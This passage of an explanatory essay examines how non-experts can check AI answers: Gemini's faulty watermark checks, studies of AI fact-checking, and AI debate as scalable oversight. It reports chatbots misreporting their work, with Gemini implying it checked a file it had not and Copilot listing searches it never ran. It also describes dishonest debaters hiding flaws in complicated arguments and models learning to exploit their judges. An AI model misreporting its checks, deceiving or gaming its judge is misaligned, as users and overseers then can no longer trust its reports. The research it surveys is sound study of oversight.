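|---|---|---|
| Real photograph | AI image | No watermark (wrong) |
| AI image | Real photograph | Watermark (wrong) |
| AI video | Real video | Watermark (wrong) |
| Real video | AI video | No watermark (wrong) |

In every chat, Gemini repeated its conclusion about the first file. Other staff reproduced the fault with different files, and it also occurred when the first file was an image and the second a video. Each time, a graphic appeared to show Gemini contacting the verification tool, so a user had good reason to think it had checked the second file.

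On 16 July 2026, Google told Lead Stories that it had fixed the fault worldwide, and Lead Stories' tests appeared to confirm this. Until then, Schenk had recommended starting a new chat for each file, which is still an easy precaution.

This was a small calibration test, and anyone with a phone and a Gemini account can repeat it in a few minutes.

An earlier case is harder to explain. On 22 January 2026, the White House posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. Less than an hour before, Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, had posted the same scene with Levy Armstrong looking composed. The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* describes three attempts to find out whether Google's AI had altered the picture:

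1. The Intercept's reporters gave Gemini the White House picture, a cropped copy of it and Noem's version. Gemini answered that, according to SynthID, Google's AI had probably generated or modified the first two. The Intercept published a story on this basis.
2. After Google failed to reproduce the result, the reporters asked again. Gemini didn't mention SynthID, called the White House picture "an authentic photograph" and described Levy Armstrong as stoic.
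3. Less than an hour later, Gemini answered that SynthID had found that the picture was not made with Google's AI.

Gemini's second answer was certainly wrong. Levy Armstrong wasn't crying, according to her lawyer, who was at the arrest, and the White House didn't dispute that the picture was doctored. The first and third answers contradict each other, but nobody outside Google can tell which was right. Either SynthID first detected a nonexistent watermark, or it later missed a real one, or Gemini misreported a result. Google's spokesperson couldn't explain the discrepancy, and The Intercept hadn't kept the exact wording of its first question.

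The description of a stoic woman fits Noem's version, so Gemini may have confused the two files. It may also have skipped the watermark check in the second attempt and judged the picture from its appearance. Either way, the user gets a fluent paragraph and can't tell from it what was checked. The same problem arose when Copilot listed image searches it never ran. A separate website with a fixed result avoids it.

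Chatbots can also add false details to a correct result. Novak had Gemini create a picture of Donald Trump and the Texas attorney general Ken Paxton on a golf course with Grimace, a McDonald's mascot. When he uploaded the picture back to Gemini, it correctly identified the image as made or edited with AI. It then claimed that the original photograph, without Grimace, was taken in March 2024 at Trump's golf club in West Palm Beach. Novak could find no such photograph, and the link Gemini provided led to a different picture, of the two men shaking hands.

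### Five politicians' pictures

Using a separate website avoids the chatbot's errors, but the watermark reader can still make its own. Full Fact (2026) reported on 21 October that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

The politicians' word isn't conclusive, because a person can post a picture without knowing that a colleague or a phone app used AI to edit it. But Google's decision to update the detector suggests that at least some of the five were false positives. At the 0.1% rate in Google's earlier test, five false positives would be normal among 5,000 real pictures, but five among a hundred would mean that the detector performed far worse than in the test.

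Simons wrote that a SynthID mark "almost guarantees" that AI generated a file. After Full Fact's investigation, that seems a little too confident. In its guidance for the website, as Rijo reports it, Google says that the system can very rarely find a mark in unmarked content, and recommends gathering other evidence before making a decision. If the system flags a politician's photograph, an obvious check is to compare it with other people's pictures of the same event.

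### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.2* requires large AI companies to offer a free public tool for assessing whether their own systems created or altered an image, video or audio file. Companies may limit access to the tool to protect their systems' security. The Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) describes the duty as covering publicly accessible systems with more than a million monthly users. The bill also moved the law's first enforcement date to 2 August 2026, according to Seers' *California's AI Transparency Act*.

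Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), the marking duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems launched on or after that date, and older systems have had to comply since 2 December.

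The EU's commitment to free checkers comes from a separate code of practice, which the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes as voluntary. Companies that sign it must provide detection tools, in most cases free of charge, according to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content*. The code makes tools that recognise unmarked AI content optional, on the grounds that they are too immature.

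The marks may not be good enough, especially for text. Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, tested three text watermarks, including a version of SynthID's, against American standards for court evidence and concluded that they weren't ready. A layperson deciding whether to share a post needs less certainty than a court, but a university accusing a student of cheating should arguably want nearly as much.

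California's law also lets each company build a tool that recognises only its own output, so a person may have to upload the same picture to several websites. PPC Land's *Explaining SynthID* reports that Google signed the stricter European code on 24 July and that signatories must make their detection interoperable by 2 February 2027. That should leave people with fewer websites to try, but none of them would flag a fake flood photograph from a model that runs on a home computer and adds no watermark.

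## What people do with an AI checker's verdict

A checker's error rate does not measure how people use its verdict. A reader who types the toll of 212 into a search engine may open the links in the AI summary, accept the summary without opening them, or reject a correct answer because she distrusts AI. The check therefore depends on both the tool and the person, and a false claim misleads her only if neither catches it.

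### How often people open the sources

In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) recorded the browsing of 900 consenting US adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked on a source cited in the Overview in about 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an Overview. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an Overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

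The 1% may be slightly too low. The researchers counted only the first three links in each summary, and they collected the pages in April, by which time Google could have changed some of the links.

The study shows that links to cited sources protect few people in practice, because hardly anyone will open them and find out that a summary misreports its sources. But the 1% click rate doesn't show that people took the other 99% of summaries on trust. Someone who looks up a shop's opening hours has little reason to check the answer. If people doubted the summary in one visit out of 20, a 1% click rate could mean that a fifth of the doubters went straight to a cited source. Others may have checked by scrolling down or searching again. Some of the people who clicked may just have wanted to read more.

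Chatbot answers often give people no source to open. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 368,644 replies that users wrote to checkable chatbot answers. About 32% of the answers appealed to research, reports, experts or some other authority, while 1.3% contained a web address, although the saved conversations may have lost some links. In 28.7% of the replies, the user asked for support or disputed the answer. This figure leaves out people who read an answer and left without replying, and it covers only checks addressed to the same chatbot.

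People look at evidence much more often when doing so takes little effort. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people assessed an AI system's verdicts on eight claims and could open two documents beside each verdict. Of these people, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. In earlier experiments with links to other websites, 10% to 28% of people clicked. Written explanations reduced checking. Among people who saw only a verdict and a certainty score, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those who also got a written explanation.

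These participants were paid to assess the claims, and the researchers had told them that the documents were reasonably reliable. The 64% therefore better reflects what people can do than what they usually do. Even so, when the AI's verdict was wrong, they chose to use it 35.7% of the time.

### When the explanation is wrong

The best-known experiment on this problem used GPT-3.5, which is now long out of date. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge 20 difficult claims each, half of them true. People with no help were right 59% of the time. Those who read Wikipedia passages were right 73% of the time and took about two and a half minutes per claim. Those who read ChatGPT's explanation did equally well (74%) in about one minute.

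When ChatGPT's explanation of a claim was wrong, the accuracy of people who read it fell to 35%, compared with 54% for people who read passages about the same claims. ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims, so someone who always copied its verdicts would have done slightly better overall than the people who read its explanations. Showing people arguments for both sides made them less likely to accept errors, but they did no better overall than people who read the passages.

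Accurate verdicts don't guarantee better judgment either. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed people an AI model's fact-checks of political headlines. The model identified 90% of the false headlines, but its fact-checks didn't help people tell true headlines from false ones, while fact-checks by humans did. People who chose to view the AI fact-checks were more likely to believe false headlines, though they may have already differed from the others.

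A newer experiment is closer to the case of a reader with two chatbots. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people 15 AI-written answers about three articles on threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could consult the whole article, and another saw three passages that simple search software had picked from it. The third group saw an explanation that the researchers described to them as coming from "a different AI" that would check the answer.

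The groups' overall accuracy was similar (85.7%, 83.1% and 80.8%), and the differences could be due to chance. But the groups made very different mistakes. The error rates below are approximate and are calculated from each group's accuracy and how often it accepted an answer.

| What people could consult | Time per answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 46 seconds | 26% | 9% |
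| Three passages | 33 seconds | 19% | 16% |
| Second AI's explanation | 25 seconds | 60% | 2% |

When people had the AI explanation, about 79% of the answers they accepted were right, compared with 70% if they had accepted every answer. When they had the passages, about 91% of the answers they accepted were right.

The researchers had instructed the second AI to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, which made it a poor checker, though it sometimes objected anyway. The 60% therefore measures what people do when a checker argues for a mistake, not how often ordinary checkers do so. Still, a user who asks a second chatbot "Why is this right?" gives it much the same instruction as the researchers did.

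The explanations also led people to trust the first AI more than the other groups did, although they rated the explanations as no more trustworthy than the passages or the article. The explanations made people much more willing to accept lists and summaries, but had little effect on how often they accepted simple answers such as a place name. A single death toll is more like a place name, so an explanation may be less likely to mislead the reader about it than about a long account of why the flood happened.

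Human review may add little even when people have other tools. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), people checked articles about data with an AI checker and manual tools. On misleading claims, the AI's verdicts were right 12 times out of 29, and the participants' were right 15 times.

### After the checker has gone

Conversations with an AI system can correct false beliefs, and not only because people defer to AI. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conspiracy beliefs, found that people changed their minds more when the AI used evidence and reasoned rebuttal, and that building rapport did not have the same effect. A single message tailored to the person's belief achieved about 79% of what a full conversation did. The paper also cites an experiment in which people who thought they were talking to a human expert changed their beliefs by a similar amount. This is helpful when the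 evidence is real, but a layperson who can't tell the difference may respond in the same way to invented evidence.

*Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people also learn to check for themselves. The researchers showed about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore real photographs with false captions, the same kind of deception as presenting an old flood photograph as new. Some people got links, some a written explanation, and some a chatbot that led them through five steps of checking. A control group got no help.

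The chatbot improved people's ability to tell true claims from false ones by about a tenth of a standard deviation, so a random person from the chatbot group would outscore a random person from the control group about 53% of the time. The links and the written explanation had no clear effect on this measure, but all three made people slightly less willing to share false claims.

A week later, the chatbot group had no advantage. Jaidka and colleagues argue that it had fallen behind, but the evidence for this is weaker. The decline across all three countries could be chance (p = 0.09), and the clearest declines appeared in single countries under particular ways of measuring. The researchers ran the experiment between October 2024 and February 2025 with a scripted dialogue on an older model, so a current chatbot might produce a larger immediate gain.

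A smaller study, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), had a more worrying result. It followed 67 people for a month as they judged news items with and without a GPT-4o chatbot. Talking to the chatbot raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points on average, though the checker was unusually reliable because the researchers had already removed the six items it got wrong. But by week four, people's accuracy on new items immediately after the AI session was 15.3 points lower than in the first week.

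The study had no group that worked without AI throughout, so boredom or harder items could explain the decline. At the start of each session, before people had used the chatbot, the decline was only 6.8 points and could be due to chance. Both studies suggest that people who use a checker don't learn to manage without it, but neither shows convincingly that it leaves them worse than before.

### Help that makes an answer easier to verify

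Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that AI advice often fails to improve decisions because an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. In their example, if an AI system says only that a maze has a way out, a person must trust it or solve the maze herself. If it draws the route, she can check whether the line crosses a wall. She can catch its mistakes this way even if it is worse at mazes than she is. However, a route that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no way out.

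Most explanations don't let a person check whether the AI's answer is right. An AI system that rates a film review as positive may highlight the words "the special effects wowed me" even if the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. The highlighted words show what influenced the system, but not whether its rating is right. An explanation can also be wrong when the answer is right, so a person who notices the bad reasoning may reject a correct answer.

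Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier research by whether the explanation allowed verification. In the five where it did, people working with AI did better than either people or AI alone. The other 24 included no clear case of an explanation achieving this. Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, which weakens the evidence.

Later evidence mostly fits Fok and Weld's argument. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who could compare an answer with the passages caught most of the errors. They were no more accurate than people with the whole article, but faster, which Fok and Weld also count as an improvement. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when verifying an answer took less effort than working it out. But these seem to be the maze experiments Fok and Weld drew on, so they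 don't add separate support.

Suppose a chatbot supports the toll of 212 with a link to a bulletin from Nepal's disaster authority. The reader can open it and look for the number. If the chatbot argues instead that 212 is plausible given the valley's population, she can't tell whether the reasoning is sound. Even the bulletin shows only that the claim has support. Fok and Weld's own example of a verifiable answer, a passage that gives Einstein's birthplace, depends on the reader already trusting the source.

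### Making people answer first

Designers have also tried cognitive forcing, in which the system makes people stop and think, for example by withholding its answer until they have given their own. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which such measures reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did. People often found the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome.

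The effect of forcing measures varies a lot with the task. *AI Watchdog* reports that they worked better than explanations in one-off decisions, but it also cites a study in which three such measures failed when 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research on AI hallucinations in which forcing measures, such as having people read the material first, may have made people more likely to follow the AI.

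When forcing works, it doesn't make the answer any easier to verify, so Fok and Weld's principle can't be the only way to improve decisions with AI. Forcing gets people to use knowledge they already have and keeps them from copying the AI's mistake before they have thought about the question. This helps a doctor reading a scan. But a layperson who has to guess the death toll first has very little knowledge to use, and if she guesses 50 and the chatbot answers 212, she learns almost nothing from the disagreement.

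Showing how confident the AI is doesn't help much either. Warren and colleagues ran an experiment with 5,151 people alongside their survey of chatbot users. Labels about confidence or sources had only small effects on how people saw an answer, and those effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right.

### People with strong checking habits

Academic researchers check sources as part of their job, so we might expect them to do better. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible* (Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha, 2026), 16 PhD students and postdoctoral researchers used chatbots for their own work while thinking aloud. The authors didn't tell them beforehand that the study was about verification.

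Many of their checks were good. They looked up references in Google Scholar, checked who the authors were, and searched papers for the passage a chatbot was supposedly summarising. One didn't trust ChatGPT's arithmetic and recalculated an example in a programming tool. Some compared several chatbots. But six put off checking until they needed the information for a paper or other research, and others accepted small errors because the point seemed unimportant.

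A successful check could also make researchers less careful. One looked up a quotation, found that its two halves came from separate sentences in the paper, decided it was accurate enough, and didn't check the next two quotations. Another distrusted the chatbot but believed a research tool that wrongly labelled a paper a systematic review. He discarded the paper because he wasn't looking for systematic reviews.

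The researchers most often checked an answer when it conflicted with something they already knew. One noticed that ChatGPT had merged two items from a list in a paper, and went back to the original. They noticed fewer conflicts on unfamiliar subjects. One said she had never heard of a term in the answer and accepted it as useful. A layperson is in this position with every claim she can't judge, so good habits from her own field may not be enough. The study of 16 people is too small to show how common any of this is, and it probably missed many quick decisions not to check, because people don't say those aloud.

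### Rejecting what is true

People can believe too little as well as too much, although advice about AI usually warns against believing too much. Wack and Warren cite a meta-analysis of 67 experimental articles in which people were worse at recognising true news than false news. They also cite experiments in which fact-checks and media-literacy lessons reduced belief in false claims but also made accurate information seem less credible. About half of Grok's clear true-or-false verdicts on posts were "true", so a checker that only confirmed people's doubts would probably mislead them often.

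Warnings about AI can make people doubt correct information. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) found that people believed true claims less when the accompanying image carried a correct "AI-generated" label. The label described only the image's origin, but people used it to judge the claim. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer made people accept fewer errors but also reject more correct answers. In the *FYI* study, one participant stopped using the AI checker for the rest of the session after it gave one wrong verdict.

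How much this matters depends on how many of the answers are true. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are true and people make mistakes at the rates in the table above. Those who read passages would accept about 19 false answers and reject about 143 true ones, for a total of 162 mistakes. Those who read the second AI's explanations would be more trusting. They would accept about 60 false answers but reject only 17 true ones, for a total of 77 mistakes, fewer than half as many.

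In reality, people would probably become less suspicious if they kept finding that answers were right. The two kinds of mistake also differ in how much harm they do, since rejecting a correct opening time wastes a phone call but accepting a wrong drug dose could kill someone. But the calculation shows that distrusting everything an AI system says isn't a safe default, especially if the alternative source is worse.

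### Lateral reading

Professional fact-checkers avoid some of these problems through lateral reading. They leave an unfamiliar page to find out what others say about its source, instead of studying the page itself for signs of quality. This suits laypeople because it replaces a question they can't answer, such as whether a medical argument is sound, with the easier question of who is making it.

Jaidka and colleagues report that teaching lateral reading improves how people evaluate sources, often through a routine called SIFT: stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace claims to their origin. They also cite research in which gains in media literacy faded without practice. In India, an hour of in-person media-literacy training did not measurably improve people's ability to identify misinformation.

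No study seems to have directly tested whether the habit still works when the other pages are AI summaries. The browsing data give some reason to worry, since people who saw a summary opened fewer search results and more often stopped there. These differences remained after Chapekis and colleagues accounted for the length and wording of the search, but the summaries may not have caused them.

A summary can also rely on the same page the reader is trying to check. Someone who read Thomas Germain's invented hot-dog ranking and then searched for the championship might have found Google's summary repeating it, with a link to the same post. She would have left the page, as the method requires, without reaching a second source. Even when a summary draws on several sites, it combines them into one account, which makes it harder to see which sites disagree or which copied from others.

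Lateral reading can still work if the reader uses the summary only to find other pages. To check the toll of 212, she could look up who runs the site that published it, then open a report from a news organisation with its own journalists in Nepal and see whether it gives the same figure for the same day.

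## Letting two AI systems argue before a non-expert

In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, the second AI's explanations misled people because they supported whatever answer was already on the screen. A reader could instead have one AI system defend the toll of 212 and another argue for a different figure, then decide which made the better case.

The idea comes from scalable oversight, a research field that looks for ways for a weaker judge to supervise a more knowledgeable or capable AI system. It deals with the hardest form of the layperson's problem, in which there is no expert to consult. Someone who doubts a chatbot's legal advice can pay a lawyer to read it, but that option disappears if an AI system ever knows more law than any lawyer. Much of the research concerns training, where developers often reward models for answers that a judge approves. A judge who can't recognise wrong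 answers will reward some that only look right.

### The rules of a debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game for two AI systems and a human judge:

1. Both systems see the same question, and each states its answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. The judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
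4. One system's win is the other's loss, so neither gains by letting a mistake pass.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debating where someone should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the express passport service takes only two weeks. The debate stops when one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind, and by then the judge has only a small factual question to settle.

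Debates can be short because they follow a single line of argument. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below a million. She also has to state how many of them are below 500,000. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half must be wrong too, so Bob picks that half and she has to split it again. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

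Irving and colleagues make the point more general with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to solve. Let H be a simple check that the judge can carry out on a question q. With one AI system, the judge can settle questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), meaning that some answer x passes the check. With an opponent, the form becomes

∃x ∀y ∃z H(q, x, y, z)

The first debater can win a three-turn debate if it has an opening statement that lets it answer any reply from its opponent with a statement that passes the judge's check. Each extra turn allows harder questions. Irving and colleagues prove that debates can settle every question in a very large class called PSPACE, which includes who wins a game of Go with a limit on turns. The proof assumes that the debaters play perfectly and that the judge carries out the check correctly, so it doesn't show that people can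 judge real debates.

Whether a non-expert can verify AI claims by watching two AI systems argue depends on what Irving and colleagues call the central claim of their proposal, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as a hypothesis and first tested it on handwritten digits. A simple AI judge that saw six random pixels of a digit identified it 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the judge was right 88.9% of the time if the liar had to commit to a wrong digit in advance, but only 74.4% of the time if the liar could change its answer during the game.

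Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge. But experimenters usually make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, and a good chatbot is wrong much less often than that on ordinary questions.

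### People judging unfamiliar science

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the reader's situation. The researchers collected 507 judgments from people recruited online. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and lab-grown embryo models, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each. Each pair had one true statement and one that was false but plausible.

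Each person chose a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. One group then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each assigned one statement to defend in three turns of up to 100 words. Another group questioned a single copy that argued for one statement. Everyone then chose again. The numbers of people in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
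|---|---|---|
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Switched from wrong to right | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Switched from right to wrong | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Average confidence | 58 → 68 | 57 → 73 |

Consultancy changed more minds than debate did, but it moved people away from the truth about as often as towards it and made them considerably more confident. After a debate, people who started with the wrong answer were more than three times as likely to switch as those who started with the right one.

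The gain from debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028, after correcting for the number of tests), but the final score of 57.6% is still poor and, with 92 people, isn't clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group happened to start well below 50%, which makes the rise look more impressive. The pattern of switching is better evidence that debate helps than the final score.

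Some of the false statements may also have been unusually hard to defend. In a debate about American policy on supersonic flight, one side mentioned that Concorde had begun commercial service in 1976, and the other had to argue as if no reliable supersonic airliner existed. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves, without asking experts in each subject to check them.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether reading a debate helps people answer related questions. A third group of 89 people answered one question, read a debate about it, and then answered a different question on the same general topic. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second. They conclude that the benefit carried over, but 58.4% was not significantly better than chance (p = 1.0 after correction). They also point out that it was close to the 57.6% in the main debate group, but this is weak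 support because the difference could plausibly be anywhere from 15 points worse to 13 points better.

The best results came from combining several people's judgments. Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted their votes, giving more weight to more confident members. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. With an ordinary majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%, so the weighting made a difference in only about two groups. The researchers formed these groups after the experiment, and the members never spoke to one another.

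In a separate condition, small groups of people discussed a debate for three to ten minutes after reading it. Discussion didn't improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Someone who wants a second opinion on a debate should therefore probably ask friends for their verdicts separately, before they discuss it.

People's confidence was some guide to their accuracy. Among those who read a debate on the question they were judging, people who afterwards reported a confidence of at least 75 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for the whole group.

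### Disputed claims about COVID-19

People may be harder to persuade when they already have strong opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged whether claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical masks. GPT-4o, now an old model, played all the debaters and consultants. It had reference sources to cite, and the participants could ask it questions.

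Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates, and went from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancy sessions. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points for sceptics and non-sceptics alike. Consultancy harmed accuracy most among people with mainstream views, for whom it fell from 63.4% to about 56%.

A single persuasive adviser can talk people out of a right answer. In 140 consultancy sessions, a person who had started with the right answer faced a consultant who argued for the wrong one, and the person still had the right answer at the end in only 49.3% of them. The consultant was more persuasive when it was right. In the 83 sessions where it argued for the right answer to a person who had started with the wrong one, 74.7% ended with the person choosing the right answer.

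These figures also suggest that debate works better than a single adviser only when the adviser is right less than about 70% of the time. Overall, people finished with the right answer about 84% of the time when the consultant argued for it and about 37% of the time when the consultant argued against it. If people reacted the same way to a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, they would finish with the right answer about 79% of the time, compared with 70.1% after a debate.

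This calculation is rough, and a reader who knew which side a generally reliable chatbot had taken could also do better than 70.1% with a debate. But it means debate's advantage in these experiments depends partly on how unreliable the researchers made the consultant. A layperson has the most to gain from a debate when she has a particular reason to distrust the first answer.

### AI systems as judges

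Someone who finds a debate hard to follow may want to ask a third chatbot which side won. The two studies seem to disagree about whether this is wise. Rahman and colleagues found that AI judges could be more accurate than people, while Carro and colleagues found no consistent benefit from showing debates to AI judges.

| | Rahman and colleagues | Carro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | Disputed claims about COVID-19 | Little-known science and technology |
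| Debaters | GPT-4o, with sources to cite | Claude Opus 4.5, without special sources |
| People, after debate | 70.1% | 57.6% |
| AI judges as they come, after debate | 69.8% and 70.7% | 78.9–96.0% (five commercial models) |
| AI judges with assigned beliefs, after debate | 78.5% | 50.8–60.9% (the same five) |

Much of the disagreement comes from researchers measuring different things. Rahman and colleagues compared AI judges with people, while Carro and colleagues compared each AI judge with its own answers before the debate. An AI judge can be very accurate and still learn nothing from a debate if it already knew the answer. Of the eight models that Carro and colleagues tested without assigned beliefs, one improved significantly (GPT-5.2, from 84.9% to 90.4%) and one got significantly worse (Gemma 3 4B, a small model, from 72.3% to 47.5%). The changes in the other six could be due to chance.

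The assigned beliefs also differed. Rahman and colleagues gave each AI judge a persona modelled on a participant, with an age, education, political leanings and general views on vaccines and masks. Carro and colleagues instructed half of their AI judges to believe something false that pointed directly to the wrong answer, such as that nobody had managed to build a reliable supersonic aircraft. Their design therefore led to scores near 50%, and they tested whether debate could improve them. Debate partly did so for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Claude Sonnet 4's score when given a false belief fell from 13.1% to 8.1%.

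Finally, the debaters in the COVID-19 study could bring in evidence from sources, while those in the other study mostly had facts that were probably already in the AI judges' training data. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. If so, a third chatbot's verdict on a debate is probably little more than its own opinion, which may share the debaters' errors.

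Older experiments fit this explanation. According to Carro and colleagues, short debates in 2022 didn't help people answer hard questions about a text. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) tested longer debates in which the debaters could quote from the text but the judge couldn't read all of it, and these worked better than consultancy. A 2024 experiment with AI debaters had similar results. But when other researchers that year gave judges and debaters the same information, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone. In the successful experiments, the debaters may have helped mostly by finding the right passage.

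Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested debate as a training signal in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), with weaker AI models judging stronger ones' answers to programming and logic problems. Debate did better than consultancy only in the three of five pairings where the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them.

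### Arguments nobody can untangle

A dishonest debater can win by making the argument too complicated for anyone to find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano describe this problem in *Debate update*. They ran into it around 2020, when they had people debate physics questions in front of human judges. They found rules to stop evasive answers and ambiguous wording, but no rule to stop arguments with a fatal flaw that neither debater could find.

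Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that mathematicians know is not prime, although nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater wants to show that it has no factors. He picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false. But the honest debater can't tell which, because being able to tell would help her find the factors. She can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same when she presents a sound proof.

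Barnes and Christiano concede that a judge might see through this trick. Their physics debates were harder, because the honest arguments were also long and depended on every step. An honest explanation of one problem about icebergs had more than 20 parts and was still far from complete. If one of a hundred steps is false and nobody knows which, a judge who checks ten at random has a 10% chance of finding it.

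*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a different game to deal with such arguments. One AI system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, only states how likely each smaller claim is to be true and doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover must then pick a probability it thinks is wrong and argue that it should be higher or lower. If neither side can find a mistake, the estimator wins and the judge doesn't accept the claim.

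This game also rejects some true claims. Suppose an argument depends on 20 independent steps all being true. If each step is 99% likely, the conclusion is 82% likely, but if each is 95% likely, the conclusion is only 36% likely. Few judges can tell 99% from 95%, so an argument like this fails even when it is sound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win if it can find an argument that doesn't depend on such small differences. They have since corrected an error in an early version of their main theorem. The theorem covers idealised debaters, and it shows only that the estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover.

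The principle is still useful to a layperson. If a chatbot's argument for a claim is too long for her or a second chatbot to check, their failure to find a mistake is not a good reason to believe the claim.

### Biases that debaters can exploit

People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. Irving and colleagues worried that if one AI opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, the other may be unable to change the judge's mind. They suggested using several judges, training people to judge better, and finding out which questions people can't judge reliably.

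The experiments with people are moderately reassuring. The COVID-19 sceptics improved as much as everyone else. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people who started with a false belief about the general topic were right 20.0% of the time before a debate and 44.4% after it. This rise isn't statistically significant by itself, and they still chose the wrong statement more often than the right one.

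A bigger worry is that AI systems could learn what persuades a judge. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that models trained against an AI judge that lacks the correct answers can learn to score higher without becoming more accurate. The debaters in the experiments by Carro and colleagues and by Rahman and colleagues had not been trained against their judges in this way, so those results may overstate how well debate works.

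Training the debaters against each other may help. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a Gemini model learned to solve mathematics problems with a weaker model as its judge. The Gemini model quickly learned to exploit the judge's mistakes when it had no opponent, but the judge stayed accurate throughout training when a critic argued against the model's answers. The critic can also learn to exploit the judge unless researchers constrain it. The judge was an AI and the problems had known answers, so the result may not apply to people judging news.

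The debaters must also be about equally good at arguing. Irving and colleagues warn that a much stronger debater may be able to lie in ways its opponent can't refute. A user who has a company's best model debate a weak free one may learn only which model argues better.

### Errors that neither debater raises

The easiest way to get equally strong debaters is to use the same model twice, as both experiments with people did. But two copies of a model are also the pair most likely to share errors, and a debate can't expose an error that neither debater detects.

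Debates are short because the judge looks only at the points in dispute and takes the rest as given. In one of Irving and colleagues' examples, a judge who knows no advanced mathematics accepts three statements she doesn't understand because both debaters accept them, then uses them to decide whether a fourth is true. This is reasonable if at least one debater would have objected to a false statement. But if both learned the same falsehood in training, she will rely on it without knowing it was open to doubt.

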